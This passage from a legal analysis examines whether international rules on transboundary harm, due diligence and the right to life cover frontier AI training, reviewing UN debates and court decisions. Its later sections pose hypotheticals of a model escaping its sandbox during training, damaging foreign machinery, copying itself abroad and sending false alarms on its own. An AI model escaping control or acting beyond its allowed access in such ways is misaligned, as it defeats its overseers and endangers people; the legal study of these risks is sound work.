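The Commission recommended a convention, and its chairman, Peter Kabatsi, presented the recommendation to the Sixth Committee in autumn 2001. The United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim* summarises the reactions. Japan proposed that a committee of all member states adopt the text as a convention. The Nordic countries also preferred a convention, for legal certainty, but wanted to amend the draft first. Colombia saw no need for haste and thought principles or guidelines would be more useful to states negotiating their own agreements. The Netherlands wanted the Commission to finish, or at least advance, its work on compensation before diplomats began negotiating. Its delegate said that, in the meantime, the Articles reflected customary law and applied to states.

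China's delegate, Xue Hanqin, welcomed the Articles as the first general rules on preventing cross-border harm and as a guide for writing environmental treaties. The summary does not record her saying that they were already law. Chile's delegate said that a generic list of hazardous activities would be useless because people identified new conditions of risk every day. An advocate of applying the Articles to AI could quote that remark.

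The Assembly put off the decision on a convention. In resolution 56/82 of December 2001, it expressed appreciation for the work on prevention and asked the Commission to resume its work on liability. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), which is resolution 61/36, recalled the recommended convention without acting on it. In resolution 62/68 of December 2007, the Assembly dealt with the Articles themselves. It annexed the text and commended it to the attention of governments "without prejudice to any future action", which in effect asked them to do little more than read it.

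The Assembly considered the item again in 2010, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. In December 2022, acting on a report from the UN Sixth Committee, it commended the Articles "once again" and invited further comments on a possible convention. It moved the item to its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

### The debate of October 2022

Seventeen speakers took part in the latest debate, on 19 October 2022. They discussed plastic waste, rising seas, deep-sea mining and biodiversity, but nobody mentioned AI, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023). This omission is weak evidence of states' views, because OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after the debate.

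The American position on the Articles' legal force matters most here because most frontier developers are American. The US delegate praised the Articles as an innovative step, strongly favoured leaving them in their current form, and said they were most appropriately treated as "non-binding standards to guide the conduct and practice of States". Türkiye's position was much the same. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, called the text authoritative guidance and saw little to gain from a convention. Algeria said the Articles could not impose obligations until they became the basis of a treaty, and China did not speak.

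Other governments based their arguments on customary law. Egypt described the duty to take all appropriate measures against significant cross-border harm as an established customary rule. Micronesia listed the most customary rules, including prevention, due diligence, notification, cooperation, precaution and impact assessment. Chile said that the Articles were not legally binding but reflected customary law.

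Chile's statement sounds contradictory but is sensible, because a document can lack legal force and still describe a rule that has it, just as a textbook on contract law can describe binding rules without being binding itself. The American statement is narrower than it looks for the same reason. The United States denied that the Articles themselves have legal force, but it did not deny that a state must take care to avoid harming its neighbours. It relied on a duty of that kind when it claimed against Canada over the Trail smelter. Its statement does, however, make it hard to argue that the United States accepts the Articles' detailed procedures as law.

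Several delegations found the text vague in places that matter for AI. Egypt asked for a clearer definition of "physical consequences", and Malaysia and Mexico wanted one for "significant" harm. Cameroon thought Article 1 was too broad and ambiguous, and wanted to limit it by concrete criteria such as the type of activity. Someone arguing that the Articles cover AI training could cite Cameroon's complaint as evidence that the wording is broad, but it is also evidence that at least one government has not accepted its full breadth.

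Sierra Leone complained that some states would rather let courts develop the law than use the General Assembly's own mandate, which is roughly what has happened on this topic.

### How courts have used the text

In 2013 the UN Secretary-General compiled decisions for the Sixth Committee. His staff searched the case law of international courts and tribunals and found only five decisions in which anyone had invoked the Articles or an earlier draft.

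In three of the five cases, the citation came from one judge or arbitrator writing separately. Judge Palmer's 1995 dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case is the most substantial. New Zealand wanted the International Court of Justice to re-examine an earlier judgment about French testing in the Pacific. Palmer proposed weighing the magnitude of the possible harm, its probability, the usefulness of the tests and the cost of precautions, and he cited the Commission's draft definition of risk in support. He concluded that New Zealand had made out a preliminary case, partly because a proper impact assessment would cost France little. The majority declined to reopen the case. The other two citations, by Judge Anderson in *MOX Plant* (2001) and by the arbitrator Michael Reisman in 2003, were brief.

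The fourth decision was *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which Argentina objected to Uruguay's approval of pulp mills on the river between them. Uruguay cited Article 9 to argue that Argentina had no veto, and the Articles generally to argue that an assessment need not cover remote or purely speculative risks. Argentina cited Article 13 to argue that Uruguay had to consult the people living across the river. The Court settled the veto question under a 1975 treaty between the two countries and found no duty to consult the public in any of the instruments Argentina invoked.

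The Court's reasoning nevertheless gave Article 7, on assessment, strong support. The Court held that so many states had accepted impact assessment that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" for industrial activities that may cause significant harm across a border. A state that did no assessment could not claim to have exercised due diligence. The law had moved quickly. In 1987, a commentator whom Pemmaraju quotes had described such a requirement as "a progressive trend in international law". But the Court also held that each state decides what the assessment contains, taking into account the project's size and likely effects.

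In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It said the principle applies generally to proposed activities, not only to industrial ones, which makes it easier to argue that the principle covers AI training runs. The Court also held that if an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, due diligence requires the state to notify and consult its neighbour where that is necessary to decide on precautions. Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without an assessment. Nicaragua's dredging of the same river posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out such an assessment or notify and consult Costa Rica. As in *Pulp Mills*, all the harm at issue was environmental.

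The remaining decision in the compilation is the only one in which a court quoted the Commission's final text in its own reasoning. It is a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, on a state's obligations when it sponsors a company to look for minerals on the deep seabed. The Chamber quoted the commentary on Article 3 to explain due diligence, and agreed that the standard changes as knowledge advances.

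The Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence. Pemmaraju reports that a sponsoring state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk because the scientific evidence is insufficient. An advocate of AI regulation would find this useful because seabed mining and frontier training are both new, private companies carry them out, and their worst effects are poorly understood. But the Chamber was interpreting duties that states had accepted by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never joined.

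The count of five decisions dates from 2013. The Secretary-General has since produced further compilations, and in 2022 several delegations welcomed courts' growing use of the Articles. El Salvador, for instance, pointed to an advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited the Articles on the threshold of harm.

### Which duties are law

The evidence for the different duties varies a great deal.

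| Duty | Main evidence | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm (Article 3) | Repeated statements by the International Court of Justice; Egypt, the Netherlands and others | Custom, at least for environmental harm |
| Assess the risk beforehand (Article 7) | *Pulp Mills* and the 2015 judgment | Custom, again at least for environmental harm; each state decides the contents |
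| Notify and consult states at risk (Articles 8 and 9) | The 2015 judgment | Probably custom in outline |
| Require prior authorization (Article 6) | Pemmaraju's opinion; a statement by Iran | Plausible but unsettled |
| Hold the decision for up to six months (Article 8) | Similar periods in a few treaties | Not shown to be custom |
| Inform and hear the public (Article 13) | *Pulp Mills* points the other way | Not shown to be custom |
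| Accept a fact-finding commission (Article 19) | Japan called the procedure customary in 2001 | Not shown to be custom |

The duty of prevention has the firmest legal basis. The International Court of Justice restated it in its 2025 climate opinion, and the follow-up resolution before the UN General Assembly (2026) referred to it as a customary duty with a stringent standard of due diligence. The Assembly passed the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic world court climate crisis ruling* (2026). A government can oppose a climate resolution for many reasons, so the US vote does not amount to a denial of the duty.

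**Prior authorization** is harder to classify as customary law. Pemmaraju wrote in 2023 that judicial confirmation had made it customary, along with due diligence and the duty to cooperate. As Special Rapporteur in 2000, he had called the draft essentially progressive development, so he must think the law changed in between. The judgments he discusses support him on assessment and, to a large extent, on cooperation. But the courts in these cases did not have to decide whether a state breaks general international law if it monitors a dangerous private activity without requiring a permit. Uruguay had authorized its mills, and Argentina objected to how it had done so. In Costa Rica's case, the government built the road itself.

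Pemmaraju's defenders could answer that authorization follows from the other duties, because a government cannot ensure that an assessment is done before a project starts unless it can delay the project. In the 2022 debate, Iran listed prior authorization among the principles that remained undisputed, although it expected controversy over how to implement them.

This is a good argument for requiring states to have the power to stop a dangerous project, which is a weaker requirement than a permit for every one. A government might have that power if it made developers report planned training runs and reserved the right to intervene. Proving that customary law requires licensing would take evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that they are legally obliged to license, as well as evidence of practice. Nearly every state licenses refineries and nuclear plants, but the obvious motive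 is to protect its own population.

**The six-month wait** has even less support. The 2013 compilation contains no decision that applied it as general law. *Pulp Mills* comes closest, because Uruguay could not build during the negotiation period but could go ahead at its own risk afterwards. But both the pause and the 180-day limit came from the 1975 treaty. The UN's 1997 convention on international rivers also gives a notified state six months to reply, but it binds only its parties. States are unlikely to converge on an exact number of months without a treaty. In 2022 Egypt asked for a defined time limit on consultations under Article 9 to prevent stalling, so it treated that limit, at least, as something states had yet to negotiate.

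For a frontier developer, the difference is large. The 58-day run in Texas described earlier would fit into six months three times over.

The drafters were unsure how much force the procedural duties should have. Quentin-Baxter's outline from the early 1980s provided that a state's failure to take a procedural step would not "in itself give rise to any right of action". His successor, Barboza, dropped that sentence but would have allowed redress only where the failure led to harm. Even now, a breach may have little consequence for a state. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations under the 1975 treaty, and the Court considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy.

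### Precaution and the right to life

Supporters of the third view would say that this sorting matters less than it seems, because states owe duties about AI under other rules that neither list procedures nor require physical consequences. Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious argument of this kind. They accept that nobody can put an exact probability on human extinction from AI, and they say that most experts who warn of it do not claim the probability is high. But they argue that such uncertainty cannot excuse a failure to regulate.

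They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where serious harm is possible and delay may make it irreversible. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond environmental protection to any threat to human survival. They then turn to human rights law. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also protect life against threats from others, including private companies. They argue that the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, obliges states to regulate AI development before anyone can prove that it would be catastrophic.

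The right-to-life argument has some clear advantages over relying on the Articles. The right is in treaties that states have ratified, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The argument also does not require harm to cross a border. An AI system that could kill everyone could kill people in the United States, and the United States cannot deny that it owes its own residents protection.

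The precautionary step is the weaker one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact scope. The United States has long denied that the principle is customary law. It did so in a 1990s trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, and the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle the question. An argument based on the Seabed Disputes Chamber's reasoning would be easier to defend, because the Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence. But precaution could then only strengthen a duty of prevention that a state already had, so the argument would be much less independent of the older rules.

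The human rights step depends on which states the Covenant binds and whether it protects people abroad. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States is a party, but holds that the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said in its 2018 comment on the right to life that states must also control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. The Committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states.

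So the argument from the right to life works best for extinction, which would kill people at home as well as abroad, and less well for an attack on a foreign hospital. It also gives other governments little role, because the state owes the duty to individuals. The right to life does not clearly require the United States to notify Brazil of a training run or consult it about precautions.

### Whether a general duty of due diligence exists

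Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by authors from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, relies on due diligence alone. It covers AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves through software tools. It says international law "arguably" obliges a state to exercise care when it lets people develop or deploy such agents on its territory. The state would have to try to prevent harm to foreign states, companies and individuals, whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

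This duty would be usefully wider than the Articles, covering development as well as use, and financial losses and stolen data as well as deaths. To put existing rules into practice, the authors recommend that governments and companies use measures such as testing before and after deployment, systems for detecting failures, and limits on what an agent can do. They do not claim that custom requires each of these measures.

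The legal character of due diligence is disputed. Penelope Ridings, the Commission's Special Rapporteur on due diligence, discusses the dispute in a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. The question is whether the International Court of Justice has made it possible to recognize a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or whether due diligence is still only a standard of conduct attached to some primary obligation, meaning a rule that itself sets out what a state must do or avoid.

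The case for a general duty begins with *Corfu Channel*, because the Court did not limit its rule about the use of a state's territory to mines, ships or the environment. Supporters add that the same idea recurs in the law on pollution, foreign residents and armed groups, and that it would be strange if the duty did not cover a new technology just because it fits none of these branches.

The opponents answer that the Court spoke of acts "contrary to the rights of other States", which presupposes some other rule that gives a state the right in question. Due diligence sets how hard a government must try, but a separate rule has to define what it must try to achieve. On this view, the recurrence of due diligence in many branches of law shows only that they use the same standard, and the duties about pollution and armed groups do not combine to create a duty about AI.

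States have already argued over whether a duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, and called this a voluntary norm. In 2021 the United Kingdom inferred from the voluntary label that state practice did not yet support a customary rule of due diligence specific to cyberspace. New Zealand had said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced there was such a rule. The Netherlands, by contrast, regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and Germany also applies it to cyberspace. Pemmaraju thinks at least some of the Articles' standards may apply to cyberattacks, and cites the scholar Akiko Takano, who finds significant similarities between cybersecurity and environmental harm.

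If governments cannot agree that they must stop cyberattacks launched from their territory, they have hardly accepted a duty to regulate the training of a model that someone may later use to launch one. This is a serious difficulty for the Just Security article because its examples are mostly digital.

Two replies weaken this objection without defeating it. First, a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule with similar content, so calling a norm voluntary is weak evidence that no binding rule exists. Second, an advocate does not need a general duty to cover the worst cases. The mines in *Corfu Channel* killed sailors and damaged warships, and the fumes in *Trail Smelter* damaged crops and timber. Both cases fit an older duty about physical harm from a state's territory, regardless of whether any duty covers stolen data. Coco and Dias have described the law on cyber harm as a patchwork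 of separate protective duties, which may cover mass deaths even if it does not cover some other harms.

The Just Security article also concedes that a private agent's acts are not the state's own, and that responsibility usually arises only for harm the state could foresee. An agent's behaviour may be hard to foresee in detail. *Corfu Channel* is also strict, since it requires that the state knew. A government would find it hard to plead ignorance after receiving test results that showed a dangerous ability, but it might try if it had never asked for any results.

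The Commission may eventually settle some of this. In the first report, dated March 2026, Ridings acknowledges a lack of clarity in the law, according to UNIDIR. When the Commission debated the report in July, Mario Oyarzábal, a member, called due diligence one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law (Oyarzábal 2026, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*). The Commission's guide to the topic does not yet list any text from the drafting committee. The project on hazardous activities took twenty-three years, so governments will probably have to decide what to do about frontier AI before the work on due diligence is finished.

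### What the other rules can replace

The third view is right that the customary duty of prevention matters more than the Articles as a document. A court would apply the duty even if the Articles did not exist, and it would not need to find that a training run met every condition in Article 1. But relying on custom still leaves a problem of scope. The clearest recent statements of the duty concern the environment, and an opponent will argue that a cyberattack on a hospital is not environmental harm. The Articles are legally weak, but they expressly include harm to persons and property.

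A court can also use the two sets of rules together. The Seabed Disputes Chamber used the Commission's commentary to explain due diligence, and another court could do the same in a dispute about AI. If the United States owed a duty of prevention for the Texas run, the best-supported requirement would be an assessment before training starts, followed by notice and consultation if it showed a significant risk. A licence would be good evidence of care and might be required, but the six-month wait would still be only a proposal.

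Other states would struggle to enforce even the well-established duties. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a state that felt threatened by a training run in either country would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but the Court could use it to clarify whether the customary duty covers harm from AI training.

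## Whether AI harm counts as a physical consequence

Article 1 requires that harm be caused through an activity's physical consequences. Anyone who argues that the articles cover frontier AI training therefore has to explain how a death in another country could be a physical consequence of producing a file of numbers, the model's weights. The answer depends on how much of the causal chain from the data centre to the death has to be physical, which might be only the death itself or every step leading to it.

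### Why the Commission added the requirement

The International Law Commission's commentary gives a practical reason for requiring a physical consequence. The Commission's topic, the injurious consequences of lawful acts, was enormous, and members agreed to keep it manageable by leaving out harm from states' "monetary, socio-economic or similar" policies. For example, factories may close when another country's central bank raises interest rates, and a new farm subsidy can ruin growers on a different continent. Governments adopt such policies all the time, and few would have accepted a duty to warn everyone affected. The Commission thought that requiring a physical consequence was the most effective way to exclude these cases.

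In the same passage, the Commission described an activity whose physical consequences across the border "in turn" cause significant harm. If poison from the pesticide factory kills the fish downstream, the fishing industry's losses can count because the poison reached the water.

The sequence also implies that physical harm at the end of the chain is not always enough to bring an activity under the Articles. A rise in interest rates might push a poor country into a financial crisis in which hospitals run out of medicine and patients die. Those deaths are physical harm, but the Commission plainly meant to exclude interest rates.

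The wording took about fourteen years to settle. In 1987 Barboza, then Special Rapporteur, concluded that the Commission should regulate activities with "transboundary physical consequences adversely affecting persons or objects" (International Law Commission, 1988). He added that the articles should not discourage the development of science and technology. His 1988 draft defined risk by the use of things whose "physical properties" made them highly likely to cause injury abroad, either in themselves or because of the place, surroundings or manner of use. His *Fifth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (Barboza, 1989) kept most of this definition and put the phrase "physical consequences" into the article on scope.

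Both sides can use Barboza's definition. "Things" with "physical properties" suggests chemicals and machinery, and in 1989 he wrote that a simple examination of the activity and "the substances involved" should reveal an appreciable risk, where a year earlier he had written "things" instead of "substances". Model weights are not a substance. But he also took into account how things are used, so something harmless in storage could become dangerous in operation.

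An advocate should not rely too heavily on the manner of use, though. Barboza's example of how danger varies was a chemical plant that threatens a neighbouring state only if it stands near the border or the prevailing wind carries its fumes across. The example concerns how and where an operator runs its own plant, not what a customer might later do with the plant's products.

### The stockpile example

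The most important passage for AI is a paragraph of the commentary on Article 1. In it, the International Law Commission required a connection "of a very specific type", meaning that the consequence does or may arise out of the very nature of the activity. The activities "must themselves have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality".

The Commission illustrated this with a stockpile of weapons. Suppose a government stores artillery shells near its border. The neighbouring state cannot invoke the Articles on the ground that it fears an invasion, because storing shells does not entail firing them in a war. But because the shells are explosive, storing them carries an inherent risk of "disastrous misadventure", such as an accidental explosion, and the neighbour can ask for an assessment and a warning on that ground.

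Earlier drafts were stricter. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), written by a group chaired by Barboza, required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". The Commission kept both phrases in the draft it adopted on first reading in 1998. By 2001 it had removed them, while leaving the rest of the paragraph almost unchanged, including the stockpile example. The Commission did not explain the removal in its commentary.

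An advocate of coverage can argue that requiring harm to follow from a law of nature restores words that the drafters deleted. A sceptic can answer that drafters often cut words they consider redundant, and that the stockpile example makes the same point without them. The Commission would be unlikely to have kept an example that excludes the choice to go to war if it had wanted to include harm that comes about through human choices. The sceptic's explanation is slightly more convincing, but the deletion is weak evidence for either side because the drafters did not explain it.

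Of the two deleted phrases, the one about natural law would have excluded more. Going to war and setting an interest rate are policy decisions, but a criminal who rents an AI model to attack a power grid makes no policy, so the phrase about policy decisions did not clearly apply to him even in 1998. The phrase about natural law would have excluded his attack, because no law of nature makes a customer attack a power grid.

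### A strict reading and a looser one

On a strict reading of Article 1, the activity and every link between it and the harm must be physical. A data centre draws current, gives off heat and may store fuel, but none of these physical qualities would cause an epidemic abroad. The danger of a frontier model comes from the capabilities its weights give it, and a strict reader will say that these are not physical qualities.

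Electronic signals alone are not enough to make a consequence physical under the Articles. A bank transfer is a pulse in a cable, so if signals were enough, the Articles would cover the monetary harms that the Commission set out to exclude. The advocate therefore needs to show more than that the weights are physical because they exist as electric charges in memory chips and travel as pulses in cables.

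An advocate can argue that some computing has a physical quality in the sense the Commission meant. Malicious code that makes a turbine spin too fast will wreck it whatever anybody believes, whereas a bank transfer matters only because people agree to treat a ledger entry as money. Such code acts on matter through a series of causes that does not depend on persuading anyone, which comes close to the "natural law" of the earlier drafts.

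On the looser reading, only the final harm has to be physical. Article 1 gives this reading some support because its text requires only physical consequences. The requirement that the activity have a "physical quality" appears only in the commentary.

The advocate can also cite the general commentary at the start of the document, where the International Law Commission welcomed the growing ability to trace the physical link between an activity and its harm, "and even the several intermediate links" in between. A death several steps removed from its cause can therefore still count as a physical consequence.

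This passage helps less than it seems to. The Commission was explaining that operators must take precautions because science had made it easier to trace harm to its source. It described the overall connection as a physical link, so the steps within it are most naturally read as physical too. For example, pesticide enters a river, small organisms absorb it, fish eat them and people eat the fish. The drafting history supports this reading. The passage was already in the 1998 draft, which also contained the words "not from an intervening policy decision", so the drafters evidently saw no conflict between allowing a long chain of causes and excluding policy decisions from it. The passage is therefore good evidence that a chain may have many steps, but not that the steps may be of any kind.

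The interest-rate example is also a problem for the looser reading. If it were enough for a chain of events to end in deaths, the financial crisis that emptied the hospitals would qualify. Anyone who prefers the looser reading therefore has to add a limit, and the obvious one is to exclude effects that reach their victims only through markets or through what large numbers of people believe. The looser reading would then depend on how the harm came about as well as on how the chain ends.

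The strict reading also produces odd results. Suppose a company in one country operates the gates of a dam in another country over the internet, and a software fault opens them and floods a town. If the company's activity at home is only computing, the Articles do not apply to the control room, which seems wrong. Most people would say the company is operating a dam, and a dam clearly has a physical quality. So the result of the strict test depends a good deal on how one describes the activity. An advocate could similarly describe some reinforcement learning as operating software connected to other people's machines, though that description would not fit pretraining.

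### The data centre's emissions and water

A data centre's environmental effects are physical on either reading. Exhaust from its generators can drift over a border, as the smelter's fumes did in *Trail Smelter*, and its cooling system may take water from a river that two countries share. The difficulty is showing that the harm is significant and that another state suffers it.

The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm* tries to measure these effects for 247 AI data-centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates cross-border "leakage" of 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of fresh water in the first year. It also reports that countries with dirtier electricity were more likely to attract new capacity, by 8.1 percentage points for each extra 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Few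 companies published the data a government would need for an assessment. Fewer than one in five disclosed emissions by project, and only 7 percent reported their water use.

The preprint concludes that these volumes meet the threshold of "appreciable harm" in the customary duty of prevention. That does not show that the Articles apply, because a government applying them would look at a particular activity and could not simply rely on the total for an industry spread over many countries. The totals average about 87,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 7.2 million litres of water (about three Olympic swimming pools) for each of 247 projects.

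The threshold is also an older one. Barboza used "appreciable" in 1989 and remarked that "significant" suggested something higher. The Commission later chose "significant".

The word "leakage" is also a problem because it appears to mean burdens that companies shift to the country hosting the data centre. Under the Articles the host is the State of origin, so a shortage of its own water is domestic harm, even if it is unfair. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft would have required states not to simply transfer a risk from one area to another when taking preventive measures. That might have helped a host country that received another state's unwanted data centres, but the final Articles contain no such rule.

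The Texas run described earlier gives a sense of scale. It would use about 200 megawatts for 58 days, or roughly 1,390 hours. If gas supplied all the electricity, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the emissions would be

200 × 1,390 × 0.4 ≈ 111,000 tonnes.

The world emits roughly 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so the run would add about three millionths of that. Nobody could trace a particular flood or drought to the run's emissions.

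Barboza quoted an Austrian ambassador who told the Sixth Committee in 1988 that driving cars and heating houses also harm other states' environments, through many sources. Barboza wanted to keep gradual pollution within the topic, but the International Law Commission also recorded the view that states could best deal with cumulative atmospheric pollution through multilateral agreements.

A large data centre next to a border river could still qualify, but the government would then owe its neighbour information only about the water.

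### Cyberattacks and pathogens

Suppose a customer uses a frontier model to break into the control system of a foreign power grid. The model finds a flaw in the software, writes code to exploit it and makes circuit breakers open and close until several transformers burn out. A hospital loses power and patients die. This passes the test on the looser reading, because burnt transformers and dead patients are physical harm, but fails on the strict reading, because the electricity that destroyed the transformers was already in the grid and the training run in Texas gave the model only the skill to carry out the attack.

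Governments already accept that code can have the effects of a bomb when they assess cyber operations. Nuno Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher at Leeds Beckett University, wrote in March 2026 about responsibility for cyber operations that use AI. He reports that several states, including Australia, Estonia, France and the United States, decide whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force mainly by its consequences, including death, physical destruction and severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

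The comparison only partly helps the advocate. Marques writes about operations that states carry out, and his approach starts from the effects. The Commission's commentary also considers the nature of the activity that causes those effects. The United States could consistently say that wrecking a grid with malware is an armed attack and that training the model behind it has no dangerous physical quality.

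Marques also discusses when someone else's act breaks the chain of causation. He separates factual causation, which depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. For example, attackers are known to corrupt training data, so he thinks a state that deploys a model cannot easily call such an attack unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain. An advocate might similarly argue that customers' crimes do not break the chain between training and harm if the developer could foresee that customers would misuse the model.

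Foreseeability helps establish a risk, but it cannot replace the physical link. In the Commission's stockpile example, it is foreseeable that a government may one day fire the shells it has stored, since that is why it stored them. The Commission still said that storage does not entail their use in war.

A model's instructions for making a pathogen would cause harm through a longer chain of events. A person would have to ask for help, follow the advice, grow the organism in a laboratory and release it before the disease could spread from country to country. Everything after the release would satisfy even the deleted phrase about natural law. The working group had biotechnology in mind in 1996, and the International Law Commission mentioned the ability to manipulate micro-organisms among the developments that had led to unpredictable consequences.

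But the physical danger arises in the laboratory, so on the strict reading the hazardous activity is the laboratory work, and the State of origin is the State where the laboratory is located. This is sensible for a licensed institute, which its government can inspect, but much less useful for a secret laboratory, because no government will assess or authorize work it does not know about.

On the looser reading, giving the advice could count, and so could publishing a textbook or a research paper. As with the steel mills and chemistry departments, whether each counts would depend on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities. The evidence on that is disputed for AI models.

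Harm can also occur without misuse. A researcher might follow a model's bad advice about containment and infect herself. The harm still depends on her decision to trust the advice, so a strict reader would again treat the laboratory work as the hazardous activity.

### Models outside their developer's control

Now suppose nobody intends harm. During reinforcement learning, a model exploits a flaw in its sandbox, reaches a factory's control system in another country and damages the machinery while pursuing a goal of its own. This resembles an explosion at the shell depot more than the customer's attack, because the danger arises from the company's product and how the company handles it, and no criminal act comes between the training and the damage.

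The model's choice of target is weak grounds for claiming an intervening decision, because the deleted phrase was about policy decisions, which governments and similar bodies make. An animal that escapes from a research station also chooses what it bites, but its keeper would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the animal.

The strict reading poses a more serious difficulty. Unlike an explosive shell, an escaped model has no destructive energy of its own and can do damage only through someone else's equipment. The advocate would need to show that software acting directly on machines has a physical quality, or that the company was in effect operating equipment connected to the outside world. Both arguments are reasonable, but each requires a broader idea of "physical quality" than the stockpile example suggests.

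If the model only copied itself to foreign servers or stole files, this would probably not count as a physical consequence on either reading. Deleting hospital records could count if patients were harmed because doctors lacked the information. The Articles include harm to property, but the Commission did not say whether data counts as property, and the loss of data alone would be a poor example of a physical consequence.

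### Disinformation and economic disruption

Political and economic harms are the easiest to classify. If a model floods another country with false news before an election, or puts half of that country's translators out of work, the damage comes through people's beliefs or the market, so it is not a physical consequence on the strict reading. It normally isn't one on the looser reading either, because a changed vote or a lost job is not physical harm.

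The Commission excluded state policies by requiring physical consequences, and that requirement applies to every activity, public or private. An advocate therefore could not avoid it by pointing out that a private company selling translation software is not carrying out a state policy.

The hard case is a false message that kills people. Suppose a model operating without instructions sends a fake warning that a dam has burst, and fifty people die in the rush to leave a town. The deaths count if it is enough that the result is physical harm. But they do not count if the looser reading excludes effects that depend on what large numbers of people believe, as it must to exclude financial panics.

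The table compares the five routes on the physical-consequences requirement only. An activity that meets this requirement would still have to meet the other scope tests.

| Route to harm | Strict reading | Looser reading | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre's emissions and water use | Passes | Passes | One site's cross-border harm may not be significant |
| A customer's AI-run attack damages a power grid | Fails | Passes | The customer decides to attack |
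| Instructions help someone make a pathogen | Fails for training; the laboratory work passes | Passes | Books and research papers might pass too |
| A model outside its developer's control damages machinery | Probably fails | Passes | The destructive energy comes from other people's equipment |
| Disinformation or economic disruption | Fails | Normally fails | Deaths may follow from panic or poverty |

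### Misuse, accident and sabotage

The stockpile example suggests a compromise between the two readings. The Articles cover an accidental explosion of the shells but not their deliberate use in war. Applied to AI, this distinction would include a model that escapes but exclude a customer's attack, as the narrowed general-purpose objection does.

Barboza's 1989 report partly supports this division. He wanted the rules to apply to activities rather than isolated acts, and described an activity as a series of acts aimed in a certain direction. An act would fall under the rules only if it was "inseparably linked" to such an activity. What the model does during its own training is part of the activity, but a crime that a customer commits months later, against the developer's terms of use, is hard to describe as inseparably linked to it.

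Sabotage does not fit neatly into this division. If somebody deliberately sets fire to the depot and the blast kills people across the border, the deaths are not accidental, but the shells' explosive properties still caused them. Nothing in the final commentary clearly excludes such a case, and a careful government would treat sabotage as one of the risks of running a depot. Perhaps the Commission excluded war because the danger of war does not arise from the properties of the stored shells, and not because war is deliberate.

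This explanation fits the 2001 text better. The Commission deleted the words about intervening decisions but kept the requirement that the harm flow from a physical quality of the activity, so the deletion helps the advocate less than one might expect. A human decision no longer excludes a case automatically, but the customer's attack still falls outside the articles because the destructive force comes from the grid or the pathogen. The case of the escaped model has the same problem.

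The example gives good grounds for excluding deliberate misuse, whichever explanation is right. It gives weaker grounds for including loss of control, since the advocate must also show that software which acts directly on machines has the necessary physical quality. The theft of model weights would probably count as misuse, because a thief who steals shells and fires them a year later in another country is closer to a government going to war than to a fire at the depot.

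If the compromise were accepted for the Texas run, the Article 7 assessment would cover the sandbox, the company's control over the model and the model's tendency to act outside its instructions. It would not have to cover what a paying customer could do with the model's knowledge of software flaws or pathogens, although those were the dangers the company had forecast.

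## Whether the hazard lies in training, use or the exported model

The Articles assign duties to the state where an activity takes place. A training run has a physical location, but it produces a file that its holder can copy and run anywhere. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry to another continent in about eleven minutes. If the model causes damage, the hazardous activity might be the training, the later use or the transfer in between, and a different state may be responsible in each case.

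*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) looks for lessons in efforts to outlaw products, such as weapons and drugs, and activities, such as slavery. A rule about a product can apply to each successive owner, whereas the Articles regulate activities, so their application depends on where the activity takes place. Chesterman also warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. That is a problem once a developer has published the weights, but much less of one while the model is still on the developer's computers.

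### The State of origin at each stage

| Situation | Activity | State of origin |
|---|---|---|
| The model does harm during training or testing | The run or the test | Where the computers are |
| The developer's staff use the model internally | Operating the model | Where the computers are |
| Customers abroad use the model over the internet | Operating the model, or the customer's own project | Where the computers are, or the customer's state |
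| Somebody abroad receives the weights | Running the copy | Where the recipient runs it |
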